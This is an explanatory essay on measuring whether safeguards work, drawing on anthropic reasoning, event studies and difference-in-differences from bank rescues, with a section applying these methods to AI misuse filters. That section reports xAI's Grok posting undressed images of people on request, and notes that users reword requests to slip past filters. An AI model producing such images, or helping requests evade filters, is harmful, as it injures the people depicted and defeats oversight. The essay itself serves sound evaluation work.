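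Uuk and colleagues argue against inferring a "temporal buffer" from the absence of catastrophe, because safety research may not keep up with capabilities and dangerous behaviour may appear only in models more capable than those tested so far. They tell policymakers to treat their findings as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". Their own evidence is limited in the same way as any past record, since it covers systems available up to mid-2025, more than a year before the review appeared.

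They also think that safety work will probably fall behind unless someone intervenes, because capability research gets far more money and moves faster. That may be right, but the argument rests on budgets, and grading the 19 studies did not test it. Their case against the buffer doesn't depend on this claim, but it should be limited, because an event-free record is still evidence against a high risk from the systems that produced it. The evaluator can't extend that reassurance to a much stronger model.

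### When nobody would be left to record the disaster

Nobody could look back on a disaster that killed everyone, so observers see a clean record whether the risk was high or low. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raises this problem, called an observation selection effect, for cosmic disasters that could destroy the planet. Nearly four billion years of life on Earth do not by themselves show that such disasters are rare, because any observer would have to find that their own species had survived.

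Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to calculate how far the effect distorts estimates of risk. Let $P$ be the probability of a catastrophe in some period and $Q$ the probability that humanity survives it. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Imagine 1,000 such planets. On 500 there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is, and 50 of those keep their inhabitants. Of the 550 planets with anyone left to study the rocks, only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high as that:

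$$\frac{P}{P(\text{eruption} \mid \text{survival})} = \frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q} = \frac{0.55}{0.1} = 5.5$$

As $Q$ approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe us out. They call the part of the possible past that survivors cannot observe the "anthropic shadow".

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) agrees that survivors' records contain fewer eruptions than the true risk would suggest, but rejects the conclusion Ćirković and colleagues draw from this. He argues that they overlook that long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel.

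Suppose, in a longer version of the volcano example, that humanity has lived through eleven periods with one eruption, and that the eruption risk per period is either one in two or one in eleven. Given that humanity survived, a record with exactly one eruption favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the probability of surviving all eleven periods is 39 per cent at the lower risk and 0.14 per cent at the higher one, so survival favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1. Together, the record and the survival favour one in eleven, the frequency in the record, by about 70 to 1.

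The general case is just as simple. The probability of $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods, none of them fatal, is:

$$\binom{n}{k} P^k (1-P)^{n-k} \times Q^k$$

The last factor doesn't contain $P$, so it doesn't affect which value of $P$ fits best. The best fit is $k/n$, just as it would be for $k$ heads in $n$ coin flips. Ćirković and colleagues give the same expression, in different symbols, when they extend their model to several disasters. If every eruption is fatal, $k$ must be zero and the expression becomes $(1-P)^n$, which is the starting point of the rule of three.

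The dispute is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Teruji Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who watches the Earth from safety. She can certainly treat humanity's survival as evidence, because she could have seen it die out. A human called Jack knows the same facts about the volcanoes as Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why being Jack should lead him to a different estimate.

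The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. People who plan to switch guns for a second round have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, while those who plan to keep the same gun have about a 50 per cent chance. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun you had, switching would be as safe as keeping it. The argument is persuasive, at least for anyone who wants to use the estimate to make decisions.

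Teruji Thomas acknowledges that the reply depends on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the original argument can work if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, but the post considers that choice of comparison arbitrary. Another forum post, *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, discusses the claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war. It maintains that there is no anthropic shadow under either of the main theories of reasoning from one's own existence.

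Even people who accept the anthropic shadow should apply it to few disasters. Ćirković and colleagues limit it to uncertain hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency we estimate mainly from the Earth's own history. They note that human-made hazards generally have no such history. The effect also shrinks quickly as survival becomes more likely. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe, the true risk under their formula would be at most about 11 per cent higher than the estimate from the record.

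The question does not arise for bank failures, Y2K or most of the harms that AI safeguards are meant to prevent. Even an engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would leave many people alive to evaluate the safeguards. The question does arise for human extinction caused by AI, but there the shortness of the record matters more than the philosophical dispute. Ten years without extinction rule out an annual risk above 26 per cent if Teruji Thomas is right and the risk stayed constant, but they do not rule out any level of risk if Ćirković and colleagues are right.

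Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical worry. A company that goes bankrupt after its safeguard fails may stop publishing safety reports, so a survey of companies still in business can make safeguards look better than they are. Evaluators can correct for this by choosing the companies at the start of the period and following all of them, including those that close.

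## Event studies: measuring the change when an intervention is announced

When a bank comes close to collapse and recovers, there is no failure to count, but the price of insuring its debt usually rises and then falls. An event study uses a series like this to estimate what an intervention did. The evaluator measures how far the series moved around the announcement and compares that with how far it would probably have moved anyway. This can work because, if traders are rational, prices reflect the effects of an event immediately (MacKinlay, 1997, *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*).

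An event study helps with the main weakness of a record with no disasters, because prices respond to the chance of a disaster even if none occurs. However, it measures what traders believed the intervention would do, and traders can be wrong.

### From an announcement to an estimate

Following MacKinlay, Pacicco, Vena and Venegoni divide the work into four steps:

1. Choose the event window, the day or days on which the news should have moved the price.
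2. Predict how the price would have moved without the news, usually from its behaviour during an earlier estimation window.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual movement. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Test whether the abnormal return is larger than the price's ordinary variation.

For security $i$ in period $t$, the abnormal return is:

$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - E(R_{i,t} \mid X_t)$$

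$R_{i,t}$ is the actual return, and the second term is the return expected given $X_t$, information unrelated to the event. Often $X_t$ is the return on the whole stock market, $R_{m,t}$, and the prediction is $\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{m,t}$. $\beta_i$, or beta, is how many per cent the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent. EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* warns against letting the two windows overlap, because the prediction would then include some of the event's effect.

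In the American bank rescue, for example, shares in the rescued banks rose by 34 per cent between Friday 10 October and Tuesday 14 October 2008. The market rose by 11 per cent over the same period, and Veronesi and Zingales calculated that these banks had an average beta of 2.2. With no special news about banks, one would expect their shares to rise by $2.2 \times 11$, or about 24 per cent. The abnormal return was therefore about 10 per cent.

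Suppose that abnormal returns in the estimation window had a standard deviation of 3 per cent a day. Over two trading days, the standard deviation would be $3 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 4.2 per cent, and that 10 per cent return would arise by chance about one time in sixty. In a panic, the daily standard deviation might be 6 per cent, and a return that large would arise by chance about one time in four. An evaluator who takes the estimation window from calm months will therefore find many chance returns in a crisis statistically significant.

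The online guide *Event Studies* gives three conditions for treating an abnormal return as the effect of the event: nobody anticipated the news, no other news arrived in the window, and the model used to predict the normal return is right. There were reasons to doubt all three in October 2008.

### What the October 2008 rescue did for the banks

Veronesi and Zingales studied the plan of 13 October, which combined $125 billion of share purchases in the largest banks with the FDIC's debt guarantee. Share prices alone would have missed most of the effect, because banks fund themselves largely by borrowing, and a rescue can make their lenders much safer while doing little for shareholders. Bank bonds traded too rarely to give reliable daily prices, so Veronesi and Zingales used CDS prices instead. A risky bond plus insurance against default should be worth as much as a similar government bond:

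$$B + PV(\text{insurance}) = G$$

Here $B$ is the value of the bank's bond, $PV(\text{insurance})$ is the present value of the cost of insuring it, and $G$ is the value of the government bond. If $G$ stays the same and the insurance becomes $10 billion cheaper, the bank's debt must have gained $10 billion.

Insurance might have become cheaper that weekend even without the American plan. Britain announced its own bank rescue, other European governments followed, and a ban on short selling that traders had feared did not come. To allow for this, Veronesi and Zingales looked at GE Capital, the largest financial firm outside the plan, whose CDS price fell about 21 per cent, from 590 to 466 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). They assumed that the cost of insuring each bank's debt would have fallen by the same percentage without the plan, and attributed the rest of the change to the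 plan. This is a simple form of difference-in-differences. If a bank's debt cost $50 billion to insure on the Friday and $30 billion on the Tuesday, they would attribute about $10.5 billion of the saving to the general improvement and the other $9.5 billion to the plan.

In the published version of their paper (2010), Veronesi and Zingales estimate a total gain of $130 billion and a cost to taxpayers of $21 to $44 billion, for a net benefit of $86 to $109 billion. The cost is far below $125 billion because the Treasury received preferred shares and warrants in return for its money. Almost all the gain went to people who had lent to the banks. In the October 2009 version, the banks' debt gained $119 billion in value while their ordinary shares lost $2.8 billion.

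To find out where the value came from, Veronesi and Zingales built an index of the risk of a bank run from CDS contracts of different lengths:

$$R = P(1) - P(2)$$

$P(1)$ is the probability that the bank defaults within a year, and $P(2)$ is the probability that it defaults in the following year if it survives the first. Normally $P(2)$ is higher, because more can go wrong further ahead. A positive index means traders think the danger is immediate, as when lenders are about to withdraw their money. On 10 October it was positive for Citigroup, Wachovia and the three former investment banks, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Across the banks, the index had a correlation of 0.96 with the percentage gain in value when the plan was announced. JP Morgan, which was in little danger of a run, lost value.

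One would expect this pattern if the plan worked by stopping a run. But only eight banks had CDS prices, and the correlation could also arise if the banks hit hardest by panic recovered most after any good news, including the news from London. Subtracting GE Capital's percentage change corrects for this effect only if every firm responds to good news in the same proportion.

Veronesi and Zingales state the largest limitation themselves. So much changed around the world that weekend that "it is impossible to estimate the systemic effects of the intervention". Using GE Capital as the comparison makes this limitation unavoidable. If the plan prevented a general collapse, GE Capital benefited too, but the calculation treats that benefit as something that would have happened without the plan. In their December 2008 draft, GE Capital's CDS prices showed the signs of a run, so it had a lot to gain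 if markets calmed. The $130 billion is therefore how much more the banks gained than a troubled firm outside the plan. It leaves out any benefit the rescue had for everyone, which is what most people mean when they ask whether it worked.

Some of the $130 billion gain may also be due to the Japanese bank Mitsubishi, which confirmed a $9 billion investment in Morgan Stanley during the same window. Morgan Stanley's shares had an abnormal return of 103 per cent in that window. Without Morgan Stanley, the gain in the October 2009 version halves to $66 billion and the net benefit falls to between $24 and $45 billion. The net benefit was still positive in every variant that Veronesi and Zingales tried, including one that replaced GE Capital with an index of 125 companies, so its sign is better supported than its size.

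Anticipation probably pushed the estimate the other way. A price moves only by the part of the news that traders did not expect. If they already thought a rescue had probability $q$, and it adds $\Delta$ to the banks' value, the announcement moves the price by:

$$(1 - q)\,\Delta$$

If traders had already been 60 per cent sure of the October plan, a $130 billion rise on the day would imply a full effect of $325 billion. Nobody knows what $q$ was. Congress had approved the $700 billion ten days earlier, and Veronesi and Zingales say that their results measure only the difference between the new plan and the old one. An event study always compares the new policy with whatever traders expected just before the news, even if the evaluator cares about a different comparison.

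A two-day window also doesn't show whether the effect lasted. Citigroup's shares fell from over $18 on 14 October to $3.77 on 21 November, and the government had to rescue it again that weekend. The December draft estimates that this second rescue cost taxpayers about $60 billion and added about $44 billion to Citigroup's value. The traders who bid up Citigroup's shares in October may have been rational, but their expectations turned out to be wrong.

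### How the verdict changed

Veronesi and Zingales had reached the opposite verdict in their first draft, and the news site interest.co.nz quoted them describing the plan as "simply a redistribution of money from the taxpayers" to investors. The table gives each version's figures in billions of dollars.

| Version | Gain in value of banks' debt and shares | Cost to taxpayers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
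| November 2008 | 133 | 112 to 135 | −2 to 21 |
| December 2008 | 109 | 112 to 135 | −26 to −3 |
| October 2009 | 131 | 25 to 47 | 84 to 107 |
| Published, 2010 | 130 | 21 to 44 | 86 to 109 |

The estimated gain fell and rose again as they changed how they calculated default probabilities, but it ended almost where it started. The verdict reversed because the estimated cost changed. Nearly all of that change came from the FDIC's guarantee, which they valued at $99 billion in the December draft and $11 billion in the October 2009 version.

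A footnote explains why. Veronesi and Zingales had assumed that the guarantee covered all new bank debt, but under the FDIC's rules it covered only unsecured debt, which has no collateral behind it. Most of the investment banks' short-term borrowing was secured, so Morgan Stanley's estimated benefit from the guarantee dropped from $50 billion to $2.1 billion. The main problem was the assumption about coverage, and a more sophisticated event study would have given the same wrong answer. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by assuming that a filter covers all of a company's products when it covers only the chat application.

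Their reading of the bank-run index changed too. In December they asked whether the plan had pushed the index below zero at the banks in danger. It hadn't done so at any of them by 14 October, and at Citigroup it did so only for a few weeks. A year later they asked instead whether the banks with the highest index had gained the most, and found strong evidence that they had. Both questions are reasonable, but the rescue looks weak by the first test and well targeted by the second.

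### The Term Auction Facility and the choice of specification

Economists disagree even more about a smaller intervention from the previous year. In August 2007 banks became reluctant to lend to each other for longer than a night. Economists usually measured this reluctance by the spread between Libor, an average of the rates at which large banks in London could borrow, and the expected overnight rate. For three-month loans the spread rose from under 10 basis points to about 90 that September. On 12 December the Fed announced the Term Auction Facility (TAF), which auctioned 28-day loans to sound banks in the hope of lowering the spread.

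*A Black Swan in the Money Market* (Taylor and Williams, 2008) found no evidence that the Fed's Term Auction Facility (TAF) had helped. The paper attributed much of the spread to counterparty risk, the danger that the borrowing bank would default, which a loan from the Fed does not remove. *The Effect of the Term Auction Facility on the London Interbank Offered Rate* (McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang, 2008) used much the same data and found that the TAF had helped.

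The main difference was that Taylor and Williams tried to explain the level of the spread each day, while McAndrews and colleagues tried to explain its change since the day before. Suppose the spread is 80 basis points for ten days, falls by 5 on the day of an auction and stays at 75 for another ten days. The average for the days without an auction is 77.5, so the auction day is only 2.5 points lower than the others. Using levels misses half the effect because the lower days after the auction are counted as part of the normal level. If the spread instead returns to 80 the day after the auction, using levels gives the correct effect of 5 points.

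Tao Wu, another economist, compared the average level before the TAF with the average afterwards, a method that has the opposite weakness. The table shows the result of each method in these two invented cases.

| Method | Fall of 5 that lasts | Fall of 5 for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Level on the auction day against all other days | −2.5 | −5 |
| Average level from the auction day on against the average before | −5 | −0.5 |
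| Change on the auction day | −5 | −5 |

The daily change captures the fall in either case, though by itself it doesn't show whether the fall lasted. Using daily changes also removes the spread's drift. Each day the spread starts from where it ended the day before (statisticians call this a unit root). Two series that drift this way often seem related when they are not, which makes the usual significance tests on levels unreliable.

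The time of day when data are recorded also matters. Banks reported their Libor rates at 11 a.m. in London, which is 6 a.m. in New York, so an announcement by the Fed later that day could not affect Libor until the next morning. McAndrews and colleagues therefore pair each day's overnight rate with the following day's Libor. Using the same date for both would mean looking for the effect before it could have happened.

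They are right about the statistics, but that does not show that the TAF did much. *The Effectiveness of Unconventional Monetary Policy* (Thornton, 2010), a review of the dispute, describes a rejoinder from Taylor and Williams. Taylor and Williams found that the results for daily changes depended heavily on the timing and on which announcements and auctions counted as TAF events. They also found that the effect Wu estimated in one sample, a reduction of at least 44 basis points in the three-month spread, disappeared when they extended the period.

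Jens Christensen, Jose Lopez and Glenn Rudebusch tried to avoid this problem by modeling many interest rates together. One component of their model captured how Libor moved relative to the rates on bonds issued by highly rated financial companies, and it dropped sharply after the TAF announcement. They simulated Libor with that component held at its earlier average and concluded that the TAF had lowered the three-month rate by 82 basis points.

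Thornton shows that this figure depends entirely on the gap between financial companies' bond rates and Libor, which widened after the announcement. Christensen and his co-authors thought it widened because banks had become less anxious about running short of cash and so charged each other less. Thornton points out that, by the same reasoning, the gap should have shrunk when the crisis began, but it grew. He also looked at certificates of deposit, which are loans to banks from investors who have no such worries about cash. The rates on these certificates should have risen relative to Libor just as the bond rates did, but they moved by only a few basis points.

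His explanation is that the announcement frightened investors. Four other central banks announced measures on the same day as the Fed, and investors may have concluded that the crisis was worse than they thought. Lending to financial companies then looked riskier, so their bond rates rose relative to Libor. Once he allowed for such changes in risk, the TAF seemed to have had little or no effect.

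An announcement like this moves prices in two ways:

$$\text{observed change} = \text{effect of the action} + \text{effect of what it reveals}$$

A useful intervention can raise a measure of danger on the day it is announced if the announcement tells people something alarming, and an event study measures only the combined effect. The evidence for the TAF supports a modest fall in the interbank spread around its announcements and auctions, but the 82-basis-point figure looks much too fragile to rely on. Because so many specifications are defensible, the analysis plan should state whether to use levels or changes and list the events that count.

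### Whether the announcement of TARP made the panic worse

John Taylor, one of the two economists who found no effect from the TAF, argues in *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses* (2009) that the way the government presented TARP may have deepened the crisis. The interbank spread had stayed between 50 and 100 basis points for a year. It rose somewhat when Lehman failed on 15 September 2008 and fell back the next day, when the government rescued AIG. The sustained rise began after 23 September, when Paulson and Bernanke asked a Senate committee for $700 billion on the basis of a two-and-a-half-page draft law that didn't mention oversight. Over the next three weeks the spread reached about 350 basis points.

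Taylor suggests the testimony showed the public that the government had not thought its plan through and that conditions were worse than people had been told. He cites a survey from that November in which 94 per cent of securities firms and banks said TARP lacked clarity about its operations. He describes the research as preliminary and the explanation as plausible, though he concludes more firmly that government actions worsened the crisis.

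*The God that Failed* (Ferguson and Johnson 2010) replies that the three-month interbank rate was the wrong series to watch. After Lehman's failure, interest rates on the shortest loans between banks rose above the three-month rate, a sign that lenders wanted their money back almost at once. The three-month rate looked calm partly because hardly anyone was lending for three months. Other measures moved immediately. Investment banks' borrowing from one of the Fed's emergency facilities went from nothing to $59 billion by 17 September, the market for banks' short-term debt dried up within a day or so, and CDS prices on the largest banks rose sharply.

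Those CDS prices did fall back before the testimony, and the economists Luigi Zingales and John Cochrane had cited the fall as evidence that Lehman's failure did little damage. Ferguson and Johnson answer that the prices fell because the government had rescued AIG, and that the government also propped up the stock market by restricting short selling. These two interventions hid the harm, so treating the calm as evidence of little damage repeats the mistake of dismissing Y2K because January 2000 was quiet.

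They also object to the method itself. They accept an event study of Lehman's failure, which came as a shock, but not of any event in the following weeks, when each failure led to a rescue and each rescue raised new doubts. They see no point in trying to separate the effects of individual events "once the avalanche starts".

Ferguson and Johnson have the better evidence on Lehman, since several independent measures moved within a day or two. Taylor's window is also far too long for his claim. In the three weeks after the testimony, the savings bank Washington Mutual failed, the House rejected TARP and Congress then passed it, and any of these could have caused a rise over the whole period. Still, if nobody can separate the effects of these events, Ferguson and Johnson can't show that the testimony was harmless either. A badly explained rescue probably did frighten some people, but we can't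 tell how many from the interbank spread.

### A promise that hardly anyone used

If prices respond to announcements, an intervention can have most of its effect before anyone carries it out. On 23 March 2020, with the pandemic closing much of the economy, the Fed said it would buy corporate bonds, which it had not done in 2008. In April it set the combined limit for its two bond-buying facilities at $750 billion. The credit spread on bonds from companies with good ratings fell from about 4 percentage points on the day of the first announcement to a little over 2 by 11 May, before the Fed had bought any corporate bonds.

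The Fed started buying the next day. Its holdings peaked at about $14 billion, less than 2 per cent of the limit, and the facility meant to buy new bonds directly from companies never made a purchase. The programme's spending is a poor measure of its effect, because an investor who knows that the Fed stands ready to buy has less reason to sell in a hurry, and if enough investors stop selling, the Fed doesn't need to buy. Deposit insurance prevents bank runs in the same way.

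The fall in spreads can't all be credited to the bond facilities, though. That same morning, the Fed also promised to buy as many government and mortgage bonds as necessary, and within the week Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion. Comparing bonds that qualified for the programme with similar ones that did not isolates its effect better.

Low use is therefore ambiguous for any safeguard. If a misuse filter blocks only a handful of requests for help with weapons, perhaps few people wanted such help, or perhaps many did but didn't ask because they knew about the filter. Like the $14 billion, the number of blocked requests measures only how much the safeguard was used, so we can't use it to work out how many people the filter deterred.

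### Applying the method to AI safeguards

AI companies announce their safeguards on known dates, so researchers can use event studies to look for market reactions. Economists have so far applied the method more to new models than to the safeguards on them. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under their economic model, investors may have come to expect slower growth, or they may have thought extreme outcomes, including both human extinction and great abundance, were less likely. Because fear of catastrophe and hope of abundance can move yields in the same direction, yields cannot measure investors' fear of catastrophe.

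A developer's share price has a different defect, because it reflects the company's expected profits and most of the harm from an engineered pandemic would fall on other people. The price could drop after the company announces a safeguard that makes the world safer but annoys paying customers. It could also rise if the safeguard is useless but pleases regulators.

Even for the part of the danger that would hurt shareholders, a safeguard's effect on the share price is probably too small to detect. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the chance that a disaster wipes out the company in the coming year from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The shares should then rise by about 0.1 per cent. If they normally move by 2 per cent a day, an evaluator would need to average about 1,500 such announcements to distinguish the effect from ordinary price movements. Bank rescues were easier to study because traders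 in October 2008 thought default was a real possibility within months.

Forecasting markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, look more promising because someone can write a contract about the disaster itself. They cannot price extinction, since nobody would be left to collect, and a sensible trader would pay nothing for the contract however high the risk. For smaller disasters, the problem is that trading ties up money. To sell a contract that pays a dollar with a probability of 0.1 per cent, a trader must set aside nearly a dollar for years to earn a tenth of a cent, which is less than a savings account would pay. The price therefore tends to stay above the true probability, and would not show a fall in the risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. These markets are better suited to more likely events in the near future, such as whether a particular company will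 report a serious misuse incident by the end of the year. But a new safeguard may also make the company better at noticing incidents, so an improvement could raise the price.

CDS contracts avoid most of these problems because a bank can fail while the insurer, the buyer and the courts all survive to settle the claim. In the worst AI catastrophes, they would not all survive to settle a contract.

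Counts of misuse are a more direct measure than prices, but interventions often coincide with other changes. Anthropic switched on its biological-weapons filters on 22 May 2025, the same day it released a more capable model, Claude Opus 4. The public had never used that model without the filters, so there is no baseline for predicting how much misuse would have occurred without them. Anthropic also said it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the extra protection. This is Thornton's problem again, because would-be attackers can learn from such an announcement that the model may be worth attacking.

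The restrictions that the developer xAI put on its chatbot Grok in January 2026 are easier to study. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them each day before and after each restriction. But several governments took action against X in the same weeks, which could have discouraged users by itself, and some users may have moved to other tools.

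A developer could design a cleaner event than any of these by running a new filter silently for eight weeks and recording what it would have blocked. This is suitable only if the requests are not so dangerous that letting them through would be reckless. Suppose the silent filter flags an average of 40 requests in every 10 million, with a standard deviation of 5 from week to week, and the figure falls to 22 in the first week of blocking. The abnormal change is $-18$, or 3.6 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be ordinary variation.

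A fall in the number of requests the filter logs may still not mean less misuse, because people who learn to word their requests so that the filter misses them also disappear from the log. The developer therefore also needs a count that doesn't depend on the filter, such as a human review of randomly chosen conversations. The model, the price and the terms of use should stay the same during the study window. The developer should also keep the date when blocking starts secret, because anyone who knows it can make their requests the week before.

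## Comparing protected and unprotected groups

An event study has difficulty isolating an intervention's effect when several things happen at once, as they did in October 2008. If a second group went through the same events without the intervention, the evaluator can subtract whatever happened to both groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Veronesi and Zingales used GE Capital in this way. The method works best when the protected group was not chosen for its strength or its need, and Mississippi in 1930 comes unusually close to meeting that condition.

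### One state with two central bank policies

In 1913 the organisers of the Federal Reserve split Mississippi between two districts. Banks in the southern half came under the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which lent freely to solvent banks during panics. Banks in the northern half came under the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose directors thought credit should shrink in a recession. The St. Louis bank made borrowers hand over two dollars of their most liquid assets for every dollar of cash.

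In November 1930 Caldwell and Company, which controlled the largest financial conglomerate in the South, collapsed. The Atlanta Fed's lending to banks rose by as much as 40 per cent, while the St. Louis Fed's fell. In December depositors across Mississippi rushed to withdraw their money. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, collected records for every bank in the state. The table shows the share that closed, temporarily or permanently.

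| Half of Mississippi | July 1929 to June 1930 | July 1930 to June 1931 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta (lent freely) | 7.1% | 14.2% | +7.1 |
| St. Louis (did not) | 3.0% | 39.5% | +36.5 |

Write $T$ for the treated group and $C$ for the comparison group. The estimate is the first change minus the second:

$$(\bar{Y}_{T,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{T,\text{before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{C,\text{before}}) = 7.1 - 36.5 = -29.4$$

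By this estimate, Atlanta's policy kept about 29 of every 100 southern banks from closing. Many of the northern banks that closed later reopened, and counting only permanent closures lowers the estimate to 16 in every 100.

We can treat these figures as the effect of Atlanta's policy only if two conditions hold. First, the two halves would have changed by the same amount if Atlanta had behaved like St. Louis, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Second, Atlanta's lending did not affect banks in the northern half. Such an effect would be a spillover, as when American Y2K repairs helped Italy.

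"The same amount" also needs a definition. If closures in the south had risen by the same 36.5 percentage points, 44 per cent of its banks would have closed. If they had risen in the same proportion, about thirteenfold, 93 per cent would have closed, which is hard to believe. The analysis plan should therefore state whether the evaluator will compare changes in percentage points or proportional changes.

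The estimated benefit also depends on the starting year. Southern closures were high in 1929–30 partly because the main employers in two towns shut down, causing nearby banks to close. If that was a one-off, subtracting that year's figures exaggerates the benefit. Comparing only the panic year gives 25 points instead of 29, so the conclusion still holds.

### Why a border makes a better comparison

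Most Federal Reserve districts follow state lines, so comparing two districts usually means comparing two sets of state laws as well. In Mississippi, the same state examiners inspected banks in both halves under the same rules. Farmers on both sides grew mainly cotton, and wages and interest rates differed little. Neither Federal Reserve bank had designed its policy with Mississippi in mind. When Richardson and Troost looked only at counties near the border, where conditions were most alike, the estimated benefit was 28 points, against 31 to 37 in their models of the whole state. (These figures add up each bank's daily risk of closing or being forced into a merger over the panic, so they do not match the table exactly.)

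In July 1931 St. Louis began lending more freely, and the gap disappeared. In the following year 14.9 per cent of southern banks and 11.8 per cent of northern ones closed, and the year after that the figures were 7.5 and 7.9 per cent. If northern banks had simply been weaker, we would expect them to have kept failing at a higher rate. The panic may have removed the weakest of them, though, so the disappearance of the gap is good but not conclusive evidence that the difference in lending had caused it.

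Richardson and Troost also asked whether frightened depositors had moved their money south, which would have weakened northern banks and made Atlanta's policy look better than it was. They found instead that northern banks near the border lost fewer deposits than those farther away. This is evidence against a flight of deposits. It could also mean that Atlanta's lending reassured people just across the border, in which case the comparison understates the lending's benefit.

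### When the government chooses whom to rescue

Banks applied to the Treasury for TARP money, and officials preferred healthy ones. Someone who simply compared banks that received the money with banks that didn't could therefore mistake the recipients' existing strength for an effect of the rescue, a problem economists call selection bias.

Berger and Roman (2015), in *Did Saving Wall Street Really Save Main Street?*, looked for the rescue's effect on jobs and bankruptcies instead of on the banks themselves. They compared the 50 states and Washington, DC, from 2005 to 2012, according to the share of each state's banks that received TARP money, weighted by deposits. In Arizona the share was 53 per cent, while Montana, Vermont and the Dakotas had no rescued banks at all. In simplified form, their equation is:

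$$Y_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \beta\,(\text{Post}_t \times \text{TARP}_{st}) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{st}$$

$Y_{st}$ is the outcome in state $s$ and quarter $t$. The term $\alpha_s$ accounts for lasting differences between states, and $\gamma_t$ accounts for changes that affected every state in the same quarter. $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from 2009 on and 0 before, so $\beta$ measures how much more the outcome changed in states where more banks got money.

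For jobs, $\beta$ was 3.243 per 1,000 people per quarter. The average share of rescued banks was 0.156, which gives about 0.5 extra jobs per 1,000 people each quarter, or 8.09 over the 16 quarters from 2009 to 2012. Most of these gains came in 2009 and 2010. Berger and Roman also estimate 1.08 fewer personal bankruptcies and 0.052 fewer business bankruptcies per 1,000 people.

They dealt with selection in two ways. The first used an instrument, something that changes who gets the treatment but should not affect the outcome by any other route. Their instrument was whether a bank had its headquarters in the district of a House member on one of two subcommittees that helped shape TARP. Such banks were more likely to get money, whatever their financial health. This method produced an estimate of 7.89 jobs per 1,000 people. The second method, a selection model devised by the economist James Heckman,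 corrects for unmeasured traits that affect both a bank's chance of getting money and the local economy. It produced an estimate of 7.86.

The agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely on the same political connection. A politician who can steer TARP money to a local bank may steer other help to the district too. Berger and Roman partly address this problem by controlling for federal and state spending, which barely changed the results.

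Their placebo test supports the result for jobs better than the result for bankruptcies. They pretended that TARP had begun four years earlier and ran the analysis on data from 2001 to 2008, when an effect could not be due to TARP. They found no effect on jobs, but bankruptcies had risen significantly more in the states that would later have more rescued banks. They suggest that the crisis hit those states harder at the start. That is plausible, but it means bankruptcies were not moving in parallel across states before the rescue, and some of the later fall may be a return to normal.

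Berger and Roman attribute the gains mainly to extra lending, especially for commercial property, but they overstate how much lending grew. Loans as a share of bank assets were about 1.5 percentage points higher throughout. Berger and Roman multiply this by 16 quarters and report a rise of almost 25 points. It makes sense to add up new jobs from quarter to quarter, but not a share of assets.

Matching is another way to handle selection. *Bank Bailout under TARP in the US* (Ncube, 2016) compared rescued banks with unrescued ones that had similar propensity scores, which are estimates of a bank's probability of receiving TARP money given its recorded characteristics. Share prices responded well to the announcement of TARP but tended to fall when a bank received money, and they fell further for larger rescues. Investors may have taken the money as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

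Ncube also studied tail risk, the danger of very large losses, measured by how much a bank's shares could lose on an exceptionally bad day. Ncube concludes in the abstract that TARP failed to reduce tail risk, but writes in the introduction that tail risk would have been greater without the bailouts. These claims contradict each other, so citing either one alone would misrepresent the paper.

Matching can only account for recorded characteristics, and Ncube gives managers' skill as an example of an unrecorded one. Matching also needs an unrescued bank that resembles each rescued one, and the biggest banks had no such match. Ncube leaves out the three former investment banks wherever the analysis needs financial characteristics, because comparable accounts did not exist. Those banks were among the most exposed to a run, so the comparison omits some of the cases where the rescue probably mattered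 most.

### When a rescue protects everyone

A rescue that prevents a general collapse also saves the firms in the comparison group. Veronesi and Zingales had this problem with GE Capital, and even a perfect solution to selection would not remove it.

Suppose the government rescues 100 banks and leaves another 100 alone. Two banks in each group failed the year before. In the crisis year 5 rescued banks fail and 10 unrescued ones do. The estimate is $(5-2)-(10-2)$, or 5 failures averted. Now suppose that without the rescue 60 banks in each group would have failed. The rescue then saved 55 banks in the first group and 50 in the second, 105 in all. The comparison finds only the difference between the two effects:

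$$\text{estimate} = \text{effect on the rescued} - \text{effect on the unrescued} = -55 - (-50) = -5$$

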